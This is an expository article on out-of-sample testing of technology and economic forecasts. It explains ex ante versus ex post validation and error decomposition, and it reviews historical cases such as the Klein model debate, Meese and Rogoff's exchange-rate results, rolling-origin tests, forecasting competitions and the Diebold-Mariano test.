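# Out-of-sample testing of technology forecasts: ex ante and ex post validation

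## What a forecast may know when it is tested

A technology forecast estimates the future value of some measurable property of a technology, such as the price of a solar panel or a computer program's score on an exam. Companies rely on these forecasts to plan factories, and governments to plan power grids and regulation. Most forecasts come from fitting a method, such as a straight line on a chart or a large system of equations, to past data.

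Out-of-sample testing checks a forecasting method against outcomes that were not used to build it. The tester picks a cutoff date, called the forecast origin, builds the method using only data from before that date, and compares its forecasts with what happened afterwards. The later outcomes are the withheld data, and the time between the origin and the date being forecast is the forecast horizon. Withholding data matters because a method with enough adjustable parts can match almost any past record and still miss the following year. Armstrong (2001) therefore warns, in the handbook chapter *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, against choosing a time-series model by how well it fits the data used to build it.

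Many forecasts also depend on another variable, an input, which econometricians call an "explanatory variable". Wright's law, the claim that cost falls by a constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative production, has production as its input, so a cost forecast for 2030 needs a production figure for 2030. Nobody has that figure in 2026, but someone testing the method on 2020 can look up production in 2020. Every test therefore involves two separate choices, whether to withhold the outcomes from the method and whether to give it the later values of the inputs. People often treat these as one choice because "out of sample" refers only to the outcomes.

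### Outcomes and inputs

Econometricians call a forecast ex post if it uses the realised later values of its inputs, and ex ante if it uses no input values from after its origin, in which case the forecaster has to forecast the inputs too. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) made this distinction in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* when they decomposed the errors of two models of the US economy. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* adds that ex post forecasts may use later values of the inputs but never of the quantity being forecast, even to estimate the model.

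A test can treat the outcomes in three ways. A plain fit uses all the data, including the outcomes. A hindcast is a forecast for a past date, computed later with a method fitted only to data from before the origin. In an advance forecast, the forecaster publishes the prediction before the outcome exists. The table combines these three cases with the choice about inputs, using an invented example in which the price of a television depends on how many sets factories have made.

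| | Ex ante: no later input values | Ex post: realised later input values |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit to the same data** | Cannot be filled | In 2026 an analyst fits television prices from 2005 to 2025 to the number of sets made, and reads off the fitted price for 2020. |
| **Hindcast** | The analyst fits the equation to 2005–2015 alone, extrapolates the number of sets from those years, and computes a price for 2020. | The analyst fits the equation to 2005–2015 alone, enters the number of sets that factories had really made by 2020, and computes a price for 2020. |
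| **Advance forecast** | In 2026 a retailer publishes a price for 2030, computed from its own forecast of the number of sets. | In 2026 the retailer publishes the equation with its coefficients. In 2031 a checker enters the number of sets made by 2030. |

One cell is empty because a fit to the whole record uses the inputs of every year, including the years after any possible forecast origin. The example in the cell beside it is not a forecast, because the analyst used the 2020 price to estimate the equation that "predicts" it.

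The bottom right cell also needs a qualification. When the retailer publishes, nobody knows how many sets will have been made by 2030, so the retailer can fix the equation in advance but not the price it predicts. This makes it a conditional forecast, one that gives the price only on the assumption that factories make a stated number of sets. The test is still strict on the outcome side, since nobody in 2026 could have tuned the equation to the price of 2030.

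Armstrong considers real-time forecasting, which he calls pure ex ante, the ideal test, but concedes that a forecaster may not be able to wait for the result. The usual substitute is a hindcast, but the person who runs it works after the events and may already know how they turned out. Armstrong also describes backcasting, which uses recent data to estimate earlier outcomes and can help when records of the inputs exist only for recent years. In his work on sales of photographic goods in 17 countries, backcasts of six years were about as accurate as six-year forecasts.

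### Other meanings of "ex post"

The terms have looser meanings outside econometrics, and to some extent within it. SAP's *Ex-Post Forecast*, a help page for business planning software, and IBF's *Ex Post Forecast*, a glossary entry for business forecasters, both use the term for any forecast run over past periods with a known demand history. Both hindcasts in the table would be "ex post" in this sense, including the one whose maker had to extrapolate the number of television sets. *Forecasting Process Summary*, from the software company SAS, uses "ex-post forecast evaluation" to mean waiting for the actual figures and comparing them with forecasts already issued. The retailer's price for 2030 is an ex ante forecast, but it would undergo this kind of ex-post evaluation in 2031.

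Eurostat's *Ex-post forecast* (2021) defines the term as a forecast that uses information from after it was prepared. The definition does not separate inputs from outcomes, so if read literally, it would include a forecast computed from the outcome it is meant to predict.

Statisticians' teaching material is closer to the econometric sense but does not always match it. Yaffee (2010), in *Forecast evaluation with Stata*, uses "ex post" for a forecast over data that the modeller set aside and "ex ante" for one that starts where the data end. Giles (2013), in *Forecasting from a Regression Model*, makes nearly the same division and points out that in the ex ante case the forecaster must also find values for the inputs. Neither scheme has a category for a hindcast with forecast inputs, the only test that reproduces a past forecaster's whole position.

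Writers use "conditional" just as inconsistently. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VII* calls a forecast conditional when the user postulates the input values, whereas Yaffee applies the word to any forecast that depends on outside variables, even if the forecaster predicts those variables first. Readers can therefore conclude little from a claim that a method "passed an ex post test" or "made a conditional forecast" unless they know which data the tester held back and which the tester supplied.

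### How the two errors add up

The econometric distinction is useful because it splits a forecast's error into parts. Take a model with one input:

y = βx + u

Here y is the outcome, x the input, β the true effect of one unit of input, and u everything else that affects the outcome. The forecaster knows neither β nor the future x, and so uses an estimate, β̂, from data before the origin and a forecast of the input, x̂, from another source.

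The ex post forecast is β̂x, so its error is

y − β̂x = (β − β̂)x + u

This is the model's own error. It contains the mistake in the estimated effect and whatever the model leaves out. The ex ante forecast is β̂x̂. Adding and subtracting β̂x in its error gives

y − β̂x̂ = (y − β̂x) + β̂(x − x̂)

The ex ante error equals the ex post error plus the input error multiplied by the estimated effect.

Suppose an electricity company forecasts how much electricity the electric cars in a city will use each day. From past data, it estimates β̂ = 8 megawatt-hours per thousand cars. On the forecast date, the city has 100 thousand electric cars, and they use 850 megawatt-hours. The ex post forecast uses the actual number of cars, so it is 8 × 100 = 800 megawatt-hours, and its error is 50 megawatt-hours.

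If the company had expected only 90 thousand cars, its ex ante forecast would have been 8 × 90 = 720, and the error would have been 130. Of that, 50 comes from the model and 8 × (100 − 90) = 80 from the input. Both errors make the forecast too low, so they add up.

Suppose instead that the company expected 105 thousand cars. Its ex ante forecast is then 840, and the error is only 10. The model's error is still 50, but the input now contributes 8 × (100 − 105) = −40. The company overestimated the number of cars and underestimated what each car would draw, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled. In this example, any expectation between 100 and 112.5 thousand cars would have produced a smaller error than the true number.

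One such result may be luck. Over many forecasts, write e for the model's error and d for the input's contribution. The mean squared ex ante error is then the mean of e², plus the mean of d², plus twice the mean of e × d. Ex ante forecasts can do better on average only if e and d tend to have opposite signs, strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the mean of d². Haitovsky and colleagues designed their method partly to find out whether real errors cancel or intensify each other in this way.

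The simple formula also leaves out constant adjustment. Economic forecasters seldom publish a model's output unchanged. They alter the constant term of an equation to allow for recent misses or for events outside the model. In a linear model, this adds one more term to the sum. In a nonlinear model, the parts also interact, so they no longer add up exactly, but Haitovsky and colleagues found the interaction small enough to ignore over the range they considered.

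Long-range technology forecasts cover a much wider range, often a tenfold change or more, so forecasters commonly work in logarithms. The split is exact again in logarithms, but in ordinary units the errors multiply. If a model is too low by a factor of 1.25 and an input error lowers the forecast by a further factor of 1.6, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.

### What each test can show

An ex post test isolates the model's error by removing error in the inputs. An ex ante test measures the accuracy a user would have received, because it uses only the information available at the forecast origin. Comparing the two, as *Forecasting with regression* recommends, shows whether a bad forecast came from a poor model or from poor forecasts of its inputs.

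Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, estimated how much errors in the inputs contributed to errors in forecasts of growth in German gross domestic product (GDP). They collected forecasts by twelve institutions for the years 1992 to 2018, together with the assumptions the institutions had published about world trade, oil prices and exchange rates. For the 620 forecasts with all three assumptions, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.52 percentage points. If every assumption had been correct, it would have been 1.13, about a quarter lower.

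That figure is estimated from a regression, because the institutions do not disclose how they construct their forecasts and nobody could rerun them with the true inputs. A worldwide slump reduces both trade and German output, so a regression may attribute to the trade assumption some error that the forecasters would have made anyway. Even if the estimate is accurate, most of the typical error remains after the inputs are corrected.

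Knowing the future inputs can help a forecast surprisingly little. In *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, Hendry and Mizon (2011) considered a model that is fully correct up to the forecast origin and receives the exact future values of its input. It can still fail badly if the process it describes changes afterwards. In one of their simulations, the outcome each period is half its previous value, plus the input, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The input averages 5, so the outcome settles around 10. Then the share carried over from the previous period rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the outcome starts moving towards 20. By their formula, the first forecast after the change is too low by 2.5 on average, although the input is exactly right. When the input averages zero, the same change barely affects the forecasts' accuracy.

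A poor ex post result does not show that the model was wrong when it was built, because the relationship it describes may have changed since. Hendry and Mizon list 19 sources of error for a model whose inputs must also be forecast, including a wrongly measured starting point, and conclude that tracing a given miss to its source must be nearly impossible. An ex post test removes the error that comes from forecasting the inputs, but it does not separate the remaining sources from one another.

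A good ex post result can overstate how well a model forecasts, because the model may fit the past using an input that nobody can predict. *Forecasting with regression* notes that forecasting the inputs is often harder than forecasting the outcome directly. One remedy is to use inputs from earlier periods. If this year's production determines the price three years from now, a three-year forecast needs only figures that already exist.

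Some models also use past values of the outcome itself, so the tester has to decide whether to supply the true values during the test period. Giles fitted a model of US consumer spending, based on income and the previous value of spending, to data up to the end of 1983, and then forecast the eight quarters of 1984 and 1985. His static test supplied the true spending figure for each quarter before forecasting the next, while his dynamic test used the model's own earlier forecasts instead. The dynamic errors were larger on average. A static test over two years is a series of forecasts one quarter ahead, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the method would be over the full two years without the true figures.

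### When time is the only input

Some forecasts use only the date as a predictor. *Introduction to Forecasting* gives the simplest form, in which the outcome is a constant plus a slope multiplied by time. If the last observation is in period n, the forecast for h periods later is β̂₀ + β̂₁(n + h), where β̂₀ and β̂₁ are the estimated constant and slope. The generalised version of Moore's law, the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, has this form when cost is expressed in logarithms.

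The only input to a pure time trend is the date, which is known in advance. The forecast input therefore equals the true input, the term β̂(x − x̂) is zero, and the ex ante and ex post forecasts are identical. The only remaining question is whether the tester withheld the outcomes when fitting the trend. A trend line fitted to all the data up to 2025 has not been tested on 2020, however close it comes to that year's value.

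A trend model usually depends on a hidden assumption about an input, so it is no safer than a model that includes the input explicitly. Say the number of electric cars in the city grows by 5 thousand a year. At 8 megawatt-hours per thousand cars, demand rises by 40 megawatt-hours a year, and a trend line fits it perfectly. If growth slows to 3 thousand cars a year, the trend overshoots by 16 megawatt-hours after one year and by 80 after five. In a model with cars as the input, this would be input error, which an ex post test would remove. In the trend model, the 80 megawatt-hours count as the model's own error, and no test can separate them out.

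### Leakage, data vintage and naive benchmarks

Leakage occurs when later information enters a test that is supposed to exclude it, which can happen even if the test has a clear forecast origin. SAP's planning software, for example, divides a sales history in two and sets up the model on the older part. It then runs an ex post forecast over the newer part, which SAP says is done to adapt the model's parameters to recent developments. This is a sensible way to prepare for the next forecast, but scoring the adapted model on the same recent data would not be a valid out-of-sample test, because those outcomes would already have shaped the parameters.

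Revised data can also include information that was not available when a forecast was made. Statistical offices revise their figures, sometimes years afterwards, and a data vintage is the version of a series that was available at a given date. To rerun the old forecasts of the Wharton model, one of the two US models examined in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, the three economists needed the figures available to the original forecasters, and they recovered many of these from old copies of the *Survey of Current Business*. Today's figures for the same quarters would have given the model a better starting point than its users had. The vintage used for scoring also affects the measured errors. Engelke and colleagues compared the German forecasts with the first published GDP figure, and a revised figure would have given different errors.

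An error is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasting task was. A naive benchmark is a simple rule that a method must beat to show skill. The most common is "no change". Another, included in the McGraw Hill glossary, is that the last change will repeat itself. For a technology whose price drops every year, "no change" is easy to beat, and a repeat of the last change is a harder test. Simple rules can still be hard to beat. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Schnaars of 98 annual series of consumer product sales, with forecasts up to five years ahead, in which the naive rule was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods.

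The choice of score can decide which forecast ranks higher. Armstrong describes the case of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant who issued tornado forecasts in 1884. Finley was right in 917 of 934 cases, or 98.2 per cent. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right in 920, or 98.5 per cent. By that count Finley had no skill, yet he warned of 11 of the 14 tornadoes that occurred, and the naive rule would have missed them all.

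## Economic models face later data, 1951 to 1989

By the mid-twentieth century, economists were already testing models of whole economies on withheld data and arguing about how to treat the inputs. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, examined a model that Lawrence Klein had estimated from US data for 1921 to 1941. The model was a system of simultaneous equations for consumption, investment, output, rents and other totals. Solving the equations together gives each outcome in terms of the inputs, which include government spending and many of the previous year's values.

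Andrew Marshall had already checked Klein's equations one at a time against 1946 and 1947. He entered the actual values of the other variables in each equation, but the consumption equation's predictions were still about 15 per cent too low in both years. The output equation's prediction for 1946 was $61 billion too high, in a year when Christ put the country's entire net product at $115 billion (both in 1934 prices). Christ dropped or rewrote the equations that had done worst and re-estimated the model with 1946 and 1947 added to the data, which left 1948 as the only withheld year.

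### The revised Klein model against two naive rules

Christ compared the model's forecasts of 13 variables for 1948 with two naive benchmarks, "no change" and a repeat of the last change. Each benchmark was more accurate than the model on 7 of the 13. A second way of estimating the forecasting equations produced 21 forecasts of the same variables. "No change" beat the model on 15 of these, and the repeated change beat it on 13. For private output, the first set of equations forecast a fall of $14.8 billion, but output rose by $3.0 billion.

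The model tended to beat a "no change" forecast on variables that moved more than usual in 1948, but Christ found no way to identify those variables in advance.

He also tested whether each equation's error in 1948 was larger than its past errors suggested it should be. Nine of the ten estimated equations passed. This is an easier test, because an equation that fitted the past badly can fit the new year just as badly and still pass. In a comment published with the paper, Milton Friedman argued that comparison with the naive rules was a far more important test. He treated "no change" as the baseline for judging forecasts, because it assumes that no forces move the economy from one year to the next.

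Friedman also considered whether Christ had favoured the model by giving it the actual 1948 values of its inputs. He thought the procedure correct, because the model was meant to make only conditional forecasts, and the first step was to establish whether it could. Geoffrey Moore of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) pointed out, however, that all but two of the inputs were values from 1947 or earlier, which a forecaster at the end of 1947 would presumably have known. The test was therefore close to an ex ante one.

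Moore then compared these forecasts with the results of entering actual 1948 values into the individual equations. The errors shrank for only five of the ten variables he could compare and grew for four, even though the extra information should have reduced them. The consumption equation was off by $6.9 billion when given the actual 1948 income, compared with $2.6 billion for the forecast made without that figure.

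Klein rejected the whole exercise. He objected that in Christ's figures output fell by more than 10 per cent between 1946 and 1947, although employment rose by 2.5 million, and that no competent forecaster would have applied the model so mechanically. As a challenge, he solved a smaller version with six estimated equations and beat both naive rules on four of six outcomes. However, he supplied the true price level for 1948, which Christ's version had to forecast, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Even then, Klein's figure for disposable income was $68 billion, against an actual $80 billion. Christ answered that Klein wanted the best forecast available, while he himself wanted to evaluate a procedure that other people could reproduce without anyone's discretion. Klein and Friedman agreed that a single year could settle very little.

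### When the forecaster does better than the model

When Marshall checked Klein's equations, he found some that failed badly even with the true input values. Klein's own forecasts had been more accurate than that result would suggest, although he had to estimate his inputs and got some of them wrong. He had forecast in advance a net national product of $121.6 billion for 1946 and $104.5 billion for the fiscal year 1947. Christ put the actual figures at $115.2 billion for 1946 and $103.3 billion for the calendar year 1947. By those figures, a "no change" forecast would have missed by about $20 billion in 1946 and $12 billion in 1947.

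The comparison is loose, because Marshall examined single equations and Klein forecast a total from the whole system. Klein also believed that Christ's output figure for 1947 was too low, in which case Klein's own forecast was too low as well. But Christ identified one likely reason for Klein's better result, which was that Klein had supplied the price level for the 1946 forecast himself, by what Christ called "an enlightened guess", instead of calculating it with the model.

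Two decades later, Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues (1972) set out to systematically separate the forecaster's effect on accuracy from the model's in an NBER study, *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models*. They wanted to rerun published forecasts with the realised inputs and with other changes. For this they needed models with a reasonably long record of real ex ante forecasts, and the exact equations, input assumptions and adjustments behind each forecast. Only the Wharton School and the Office of Business Economics in the US Department of Commerce met these conditions and agreed to cooperate.

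In both organisations, judgement entered a forecast at three points. The forecasters chose the future inputs, such as government spending. They adjusted constants in the model's equations, for example to account for a strike or a revision of the data. Finally, if the preliminary result seemed unreasonable, they might revise their earlier choices. Evans had issued his first forecasts in 1963 without adjusting any constants, which he and his colleagues later put down to "a certain naivete". They concluded that econometricians' forecasts sometimes differ greatly from those of their models.

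With these adjustments, an ex ante forecast can be more accurate than its ex post counterpart for two reasons. The error in the inputs may offset the error in the model, as the split in the previous section showed. The forecaster may also have tuned the constants to suit the expected inputs, so that they no longer fit when the true inputs are substituted. Evans and colleagues gave the example of a 10 per cent tax surcharge that took effect in July 1968. Forecasters working in late 1967 widely assumed that it would apply for the whole year. A forecaster who had expected no surcharge might have tuned several equations differently, so changing only the tax rate afterwards does not reproduce the forecast he or she would have made with correct information.

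Evans and colleagues also asked which of two equally wrong forecasts deserves more credit. Suppose both forecasts of gross national product are $10 billion too low. The first would have been right with the true inputs, while the second used the true inputs and still missed. Most observers would prefer the first, because its model was sound. A third forecast might be exactly right only because its inputs were wrong, and would miss by $10 billion with the true ones. They thought this third forecast might often be worse than the first.

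A good ex ante record therefore reflects both the forecaster and the model. To measure the model's contribution, a tester has to run the model without the adjustments, once with the forecaster's inputs and once with the realised ones. If the unadjusted runs do no better than a naive rule, the accuracy of the published forecasts comes mainly from the forecaster's judgement. A bad record can also mislead, because governments react to forecasts. If a forecast of recession prompts a tax cut that prevents the recession, the forecast will have been useful even though it was wrong.

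### Inputs that are too hard to forecast

An ex post test can also encourage a forecaster to keep an input that makes real forecasts worse. In the equation y = βx + u from the previous section, with x measured from its average, using a forecast x̂ adds β² times the mean of (x − x̂)² to the mean squared error, whereas dropping the input and always assuming its average value adds β² times the variance of x. If β is well estimated and the input errors are unrelated to u, the forecaster should drop the input whenever the mean squared error of x̂ exceeds the variance of x.

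Suppose a gas supplier's sales fall by 10 units for every degree that a winter is warmer than average. Winters typically differ from the average by 2 degrees, and everything else that affects sales adds a typical error of 15 units. A model that uses the true temperature has a typical error of 15 units, while one that omits temperature has an error of √(15² + 20²) = 25. If the model uses a long-range weather forecast that is typically wrong by 3 degrees, the error rises to √(15² + 30²), or about 34. The ex post test uses the true temperature and so favours including it, but a user who has to forecast the weather does better without it.

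The supplier could also move the weather forecast partway towards the average instead of discarding it, to keep any information it contains. An input that grows over time, such as cumulative production in a cost model, needs a different comparison. An analyst who drops cumulative production will usually replace it with a time trend, which contains an implicit assumption about production. The explicit production forecast is therefore worth including only if it is more accurate than that assumption.

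### Exchange rates and the random walk

In the 1970s the major currencies began to float, and economists developed models to explain their movements. These models fitted the data well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on withheld data. All three are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅T + a₆T\* + u

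Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, r the short-term interest rate, π the expected long-run inflation rate and T the accumulated trade balance. An asterisk marks the foreign country's value. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes that exchange rates always equalise price levels between countries, and leaves out expected inflation and trade (a₄ = a₅ = a₆ = 0). The Dornbusch–Frankel model allows domestic prices to adjust slowly and includes expected inflation. The Hooper–Morton model keeps every term, so that the trade balance can shift the long-run exchange rate.

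Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 to forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and its trade-weighted average rate against ten currencies. They first estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast each rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the data for December 1976, estimated all the coefficients again and made new forecasts, and repeated this each month to the end of the data.

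Meese and Rogoff gave the models the realised values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. They did this to address the possible defence that the models explained exchange rates well and predicted badly only because their inputs were hard to predict. The benchmark was a random walk, which here means a forecast of no change.

In the main comparison, none of the three models had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk for any exchange rate at any horizon. Statistical methods based on the past values of the exchange rate, or of all the variables together, did no better. Meese and Rogoff suspected that the link between money and prices had broken down, particularly in the United States, so they also tried versions of the three models that used price levels instead of money supplies. The table gives the errors of these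 versions, approximately in per cent.

| Exchange rate | Horizon | Random walk | Modified Frenkel–Bilson | Modified Dornbusch–Frankel | Modified Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| | 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 12 months | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
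| | 12 months | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 month | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| | 12 months | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk's forecasts were also poor. Its typical error for the yen was more than 18 per cent after a year, so a good model had plenty of room to improve on it.

A few of the many variants did beat the random walk. When Meese and Rogoff used the past year's inflation as a proxy for expected inflation, the Hooper–Morton model improved on the random walk by about 2 percentage points for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had an error of 16.0 per cent at twelve months, compared with 19.4 for the random walk. None of these successes held across currencies and horizons, and anyone who tries dozens of variants should expect a few to beat the random walk by chance.

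One possible explanation was that the models were right but a few years of data were too little to estimate their coefficients. The same two economists tested this in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983). They tried a range of values for the main coefficients, taken from earlier theory and research, instead of estimating them. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months, and beat it only sporadically at longer ones. This makes poor estimation an unlikely main cause, but leaves open whether the equations were wrong from the start or the relationships changed during the decade, with its two oil shocks and changes in economic policy.

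### Why failure counts for more than success

If a model forecasts badly even with the true inputs, errors in forecasting those inputs cannot be the cause. Its users would have to forecast the inputs, so they could normally expect to do even worse. Offsetting errors or judgement like Klein's might improve their forecasts, but neither would be a merit of the model. The exchange-rate models lost despite having another advantage in the test. Central banks sometimes change interest rates in response to the exchange rate, so the realised interest rates given to the models may already have reflected the outcome they were supposed to forecast.

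Accurate forecasts made with the true inputs are weak evidence that a model can forecast, because those inputs may be as hard to forecast as the outcome. Evans and colleagues gave the extreme example of a "model" in which gross national product equals the price level times real output, with both supplied as inputs. Its ex post forecasts are always perfect because the equation is true by definition, but it is useless for ex ante forecasting. Serious models do more than restate a definition, but the more of the economy a model takes as given, the better its ex post record will look. An ex post comparison of two models is therefore fair only if they take similar things as given.

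### Later objections to the exchange-rate result

The random walk nearly always had the lowest error, so Meese and Rogoff could say that the models were not significantly better than the random walk, but not that they were significantly worse. Twelve-month forecasts issued in successive months share eleven months of events, so their errors are related, and the formal tests then available generally required independent errors. Their follow-up paper, *Was It Real?* (1985), introduced a test that remains valid for overlapping forecasts. With more recent data, the models performed "somewhat less badly".

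Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, object that the result holds only for measures that count just the size of the error. A company deciding whether to buy a currency now or in six months may care more about whether the price will rise or fall. The random walk never forecasts either, so it cannot help with that decision. A model that exaggerated the movements could predict their direction correctly most of the time and still have a larger average error than the random walk. This objection limits what can be concluded from the 1983 result about a model's usefulness, but it does not change the finding about the size of the errors.

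*Exchange Rate Models*, a later article on this research, raises another objection by asking whether economists should expect a model to beat the random walk. A currency is an asset whose price already reflects what traders expect of the years ahead, so it moves mainly when those expectations change. Even knowing next month's money supply exactly may not help much to predict what traders will by then expect of the following decade. A correct theory could therefore forecast no better than "no change". If so, the test would still be strong evidence against using the models to forecast, but weaker evidence against the theory behind them.

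### The information in an ex ante forecast

A forecast with a larger average error than its rival may still contain something that the rival lacks. Fair and Shiller, in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, which appeared as a discussion paper in 1988 and as an article in 1989, turned to this question for forecasts made without later input values. One general way to measure such information is to run a regression on two sets of past forecasts:

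actual change = a + bF₁ + cF₂ + error

F₁ and F₂ are the changes that two forecasters predicted. If b is clearly different from zero while F₂ is in the equation, the first forecast contains information that the second does not. If b is close to zero, a user who already has the second forecast gains nothing from the first, even if the first has small errors.

Meese and Rogoff had tried something similar with their exchange-rate forecasts, though theirs relied on realised inputs. They used estimated weights to combine forecasts from different models and tested whether the combinations could beat the random walk one month ahead. A combination of all seven never did. Some pairs did, but none for more than one exchange rate, which suggests that the weights reflected chance patterns in the period rather than lasting information.

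A regression of this kind on published ex ante forecasts tests the model's equations together with the forecaster's guesses about the inputs and any adjustments to the constants, because the predicted change F₁ reflects all three. A clearly positive b would show that the published forecasts were useful, but one would have to rerun the unadjusted model to find out how much of their value came from the equations.

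## The rules of withheld-data tests and the dispute over them, 1979 to 2015

The published forecasts that Fair and Shiller studied had fixed dates and horizons. Someone running a hindcast has to choose the dates and horizons, how much data to use, and how often to re-estimate the method. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) examined these choices. Researchers had considered which series to use and how to measure errors, but had not formally analysed how to set up the test. Tashman thought this gap made their studies hard to replicate or compare.

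### A rolling test on ten observations

In the simplest design, the fixed-origin test, the tester makes every forecast from one date. In a rolling-origin test, such as Meese and Rogoff's, the tester moves that date forward by one period after each set of forecasts until the data run out.

Suppose a product's price over ten years is 100, 93, 88, 81, 76, 75, 70, 58, 52 and 49. The forecasting method starts from the latest price and adds the average yearly change since year 1 for each year ahead. The tester uses the first five years for the first estimate and forecasts up to three years ahead. By year 5 the price has changed by (76 − 100)/4 = −6 a year on average, so the forecasts for years 6, 7 and 8 are 70, 64 and 58. The tester then adds the actual year 6 price of 75, recalculates the average change as −5, and forecasts years 7, 8 and 9. The table gives all the forecasts, with the error (actual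 price minus forecast) in brackets.

| Forecast origin | Average yearly change so far | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | −6 | 70 (+5) | 64 (+6) | 58 (0) |
| Year 6 | −5 | 70 (0) | 65 (−7) | 60 (−8) |
| Year 7 | −5 | 65 (−7) | 60 (−8) | 55 (−6) |
| Year 8 | −6 | 52 (0) | 46 (+3) | |
| Year 9 | −6 | 46 (+3) | | |

A fixed-origin test would use only one row, so its result would depend on the origin chosen. The method's average error is 3.7 from year 5 and nearly twice that, 7.0, from year 7.

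The tester in this example also recalculated the average change at every origin. A tester who updated only the starting price and kept the first estimate of −6 would have forecast 69 for year 7 from the year 6 origin instead of 70. The difference is small here but grows if the trend shifts during the test.

Another choice is whether to keep old data. The example uses a growing window, which keeps every observation since year 1. A fixed-length window drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one. With a four-year window, the forecast from the year 9 origin would use only years 6 to 9. The average fall would then be about 7.7 a year, and the forecast for year 10 would be about 44. A short window adapts faster when the process changes but gives a less precise estimate when the process is stable.

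The tester must also decide how much data to withhold, since withholding more gives more forecasts to score but leaves less data to estimate the method. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found no agreed rule. In the studies they cite, the ratio of test observations to observations used for the first estimate ranges from 1/20 to 10. In their earlier work on data from 1958 to 2004, they ran one test on 1977 to 1989 and another on 1990 to 2003 to see whether accuracy had changed. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, re-estimation at each origin and more than one test period.

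### Why twelve forecasts are not twelve tests

The table contains twelve forecasts but only five withheld prices. In year 8 the price fell by 12, while the method predicted a fall of 5 or 6. All five forecasts that were too high had an origin before year 8 and a target in or after it, so their errors reflect the same unexpected fall and are not five separate failures.

The three-year forecasts overlap most. If each year brings an independent surprise of the same typical size, and we ignore errors in the estimated trend, a three-year error is the sum of three surprises. Errors from origins one year apart share two surprises and have a correlation of 2/3, while errors from origins two years apart share one and have a correlation of 1/3. The average of the three errors therefore has 19/9 times the variance it would have if they were independent. The three forecasts provide about as much information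 on whether the method is biased as 1.4 independent forecasts would.

Longer horizons make the problem worse. Twenty withheld years allow eleven ten-year forecasts, but at most two of them cover separate decades. A tester can add other series, but this helps only if the same events do not drive them all.

### Competitions in which the organisers hold the data

In all these designs, the person running the test can look at the withheld data. In forecasting competitions, someone else holds that data. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon applied a range of methods to 111 series and found that simple methods often forecast as well as elaborate ones. Critics replied that more skilful analysts would have got better results from the elaborate methods. Makridakis then organised a competition in which specialists used their own methods on up to 1,001 series. The organisers sent them the earlier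 part of each series and kept back the final observations. Simple methods again did well in the results, published in 1982. A later competition, reported in 2000, used 3,003 series.

Under this arrangement, entrants cannot adjust a method after testing it on the answers, choose a favourable origin, or quietly drop a method after seeing it fail. But the outcomes already exist, so these are not advance forecasts, and an entrant who recognises a series may know how it continued. Chance also affects who wins, especially when there are many entrants. Once the organisers publish the withheld values, anyone developing a new method can tune it to them.

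A ranking over thousands of mixed series may also reveal little about any particular kind of series. Tashman argued that competition results would generalise better if organisers used precisely described groups of series, similar within each group and different between groups.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even if two forecasters are equally good in the long run, one will nearly always have a smaller average error than the other. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives an example with two sets of inflation forecasts. Forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters have a mean squared error of 1.80, and those from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds have one of 1.92. The survey's smaller error may be due only to luck. Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for such cases in 1995.

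The tester first decides how costly an error of a given size is, for example by squaring it. For each date t, the tester then subtracts the second forecast's loss from the first's:

d_t = L(e₁,t) − L(e₂,t)

Here e₁,t and e₂,t are the two errors and L is the chosen measure of loss. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / se(d̄)

If the two methods have the same expected loss and each has made many forecasts, DM follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 only 5 per cent of the time. A value beyond that range is therefore evidence that one method really is more accurate.

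In the inflation example d̄ is 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12. Suppose there are 100 forecasts and the differences are unrelated to one another, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is then 1.2/√100 = 0.12 and DM is −1, well within the range of chance. With the same gap and standard deviation, DM would reach −1.96 at about 385 forecasts. If the forecasts overlap, the standard error has to account for the overlap, and the test usually requires even more of them. No such correction makes the test reliable with only three forecasts, because the normal distribution is an approximation for large samples.

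The test also requires the average and spread of the differences to stay roughly constant. If one method steadily gets worse relative to the other, there is no single average difference to estimate. Diebold recommends plotting the differences to check.

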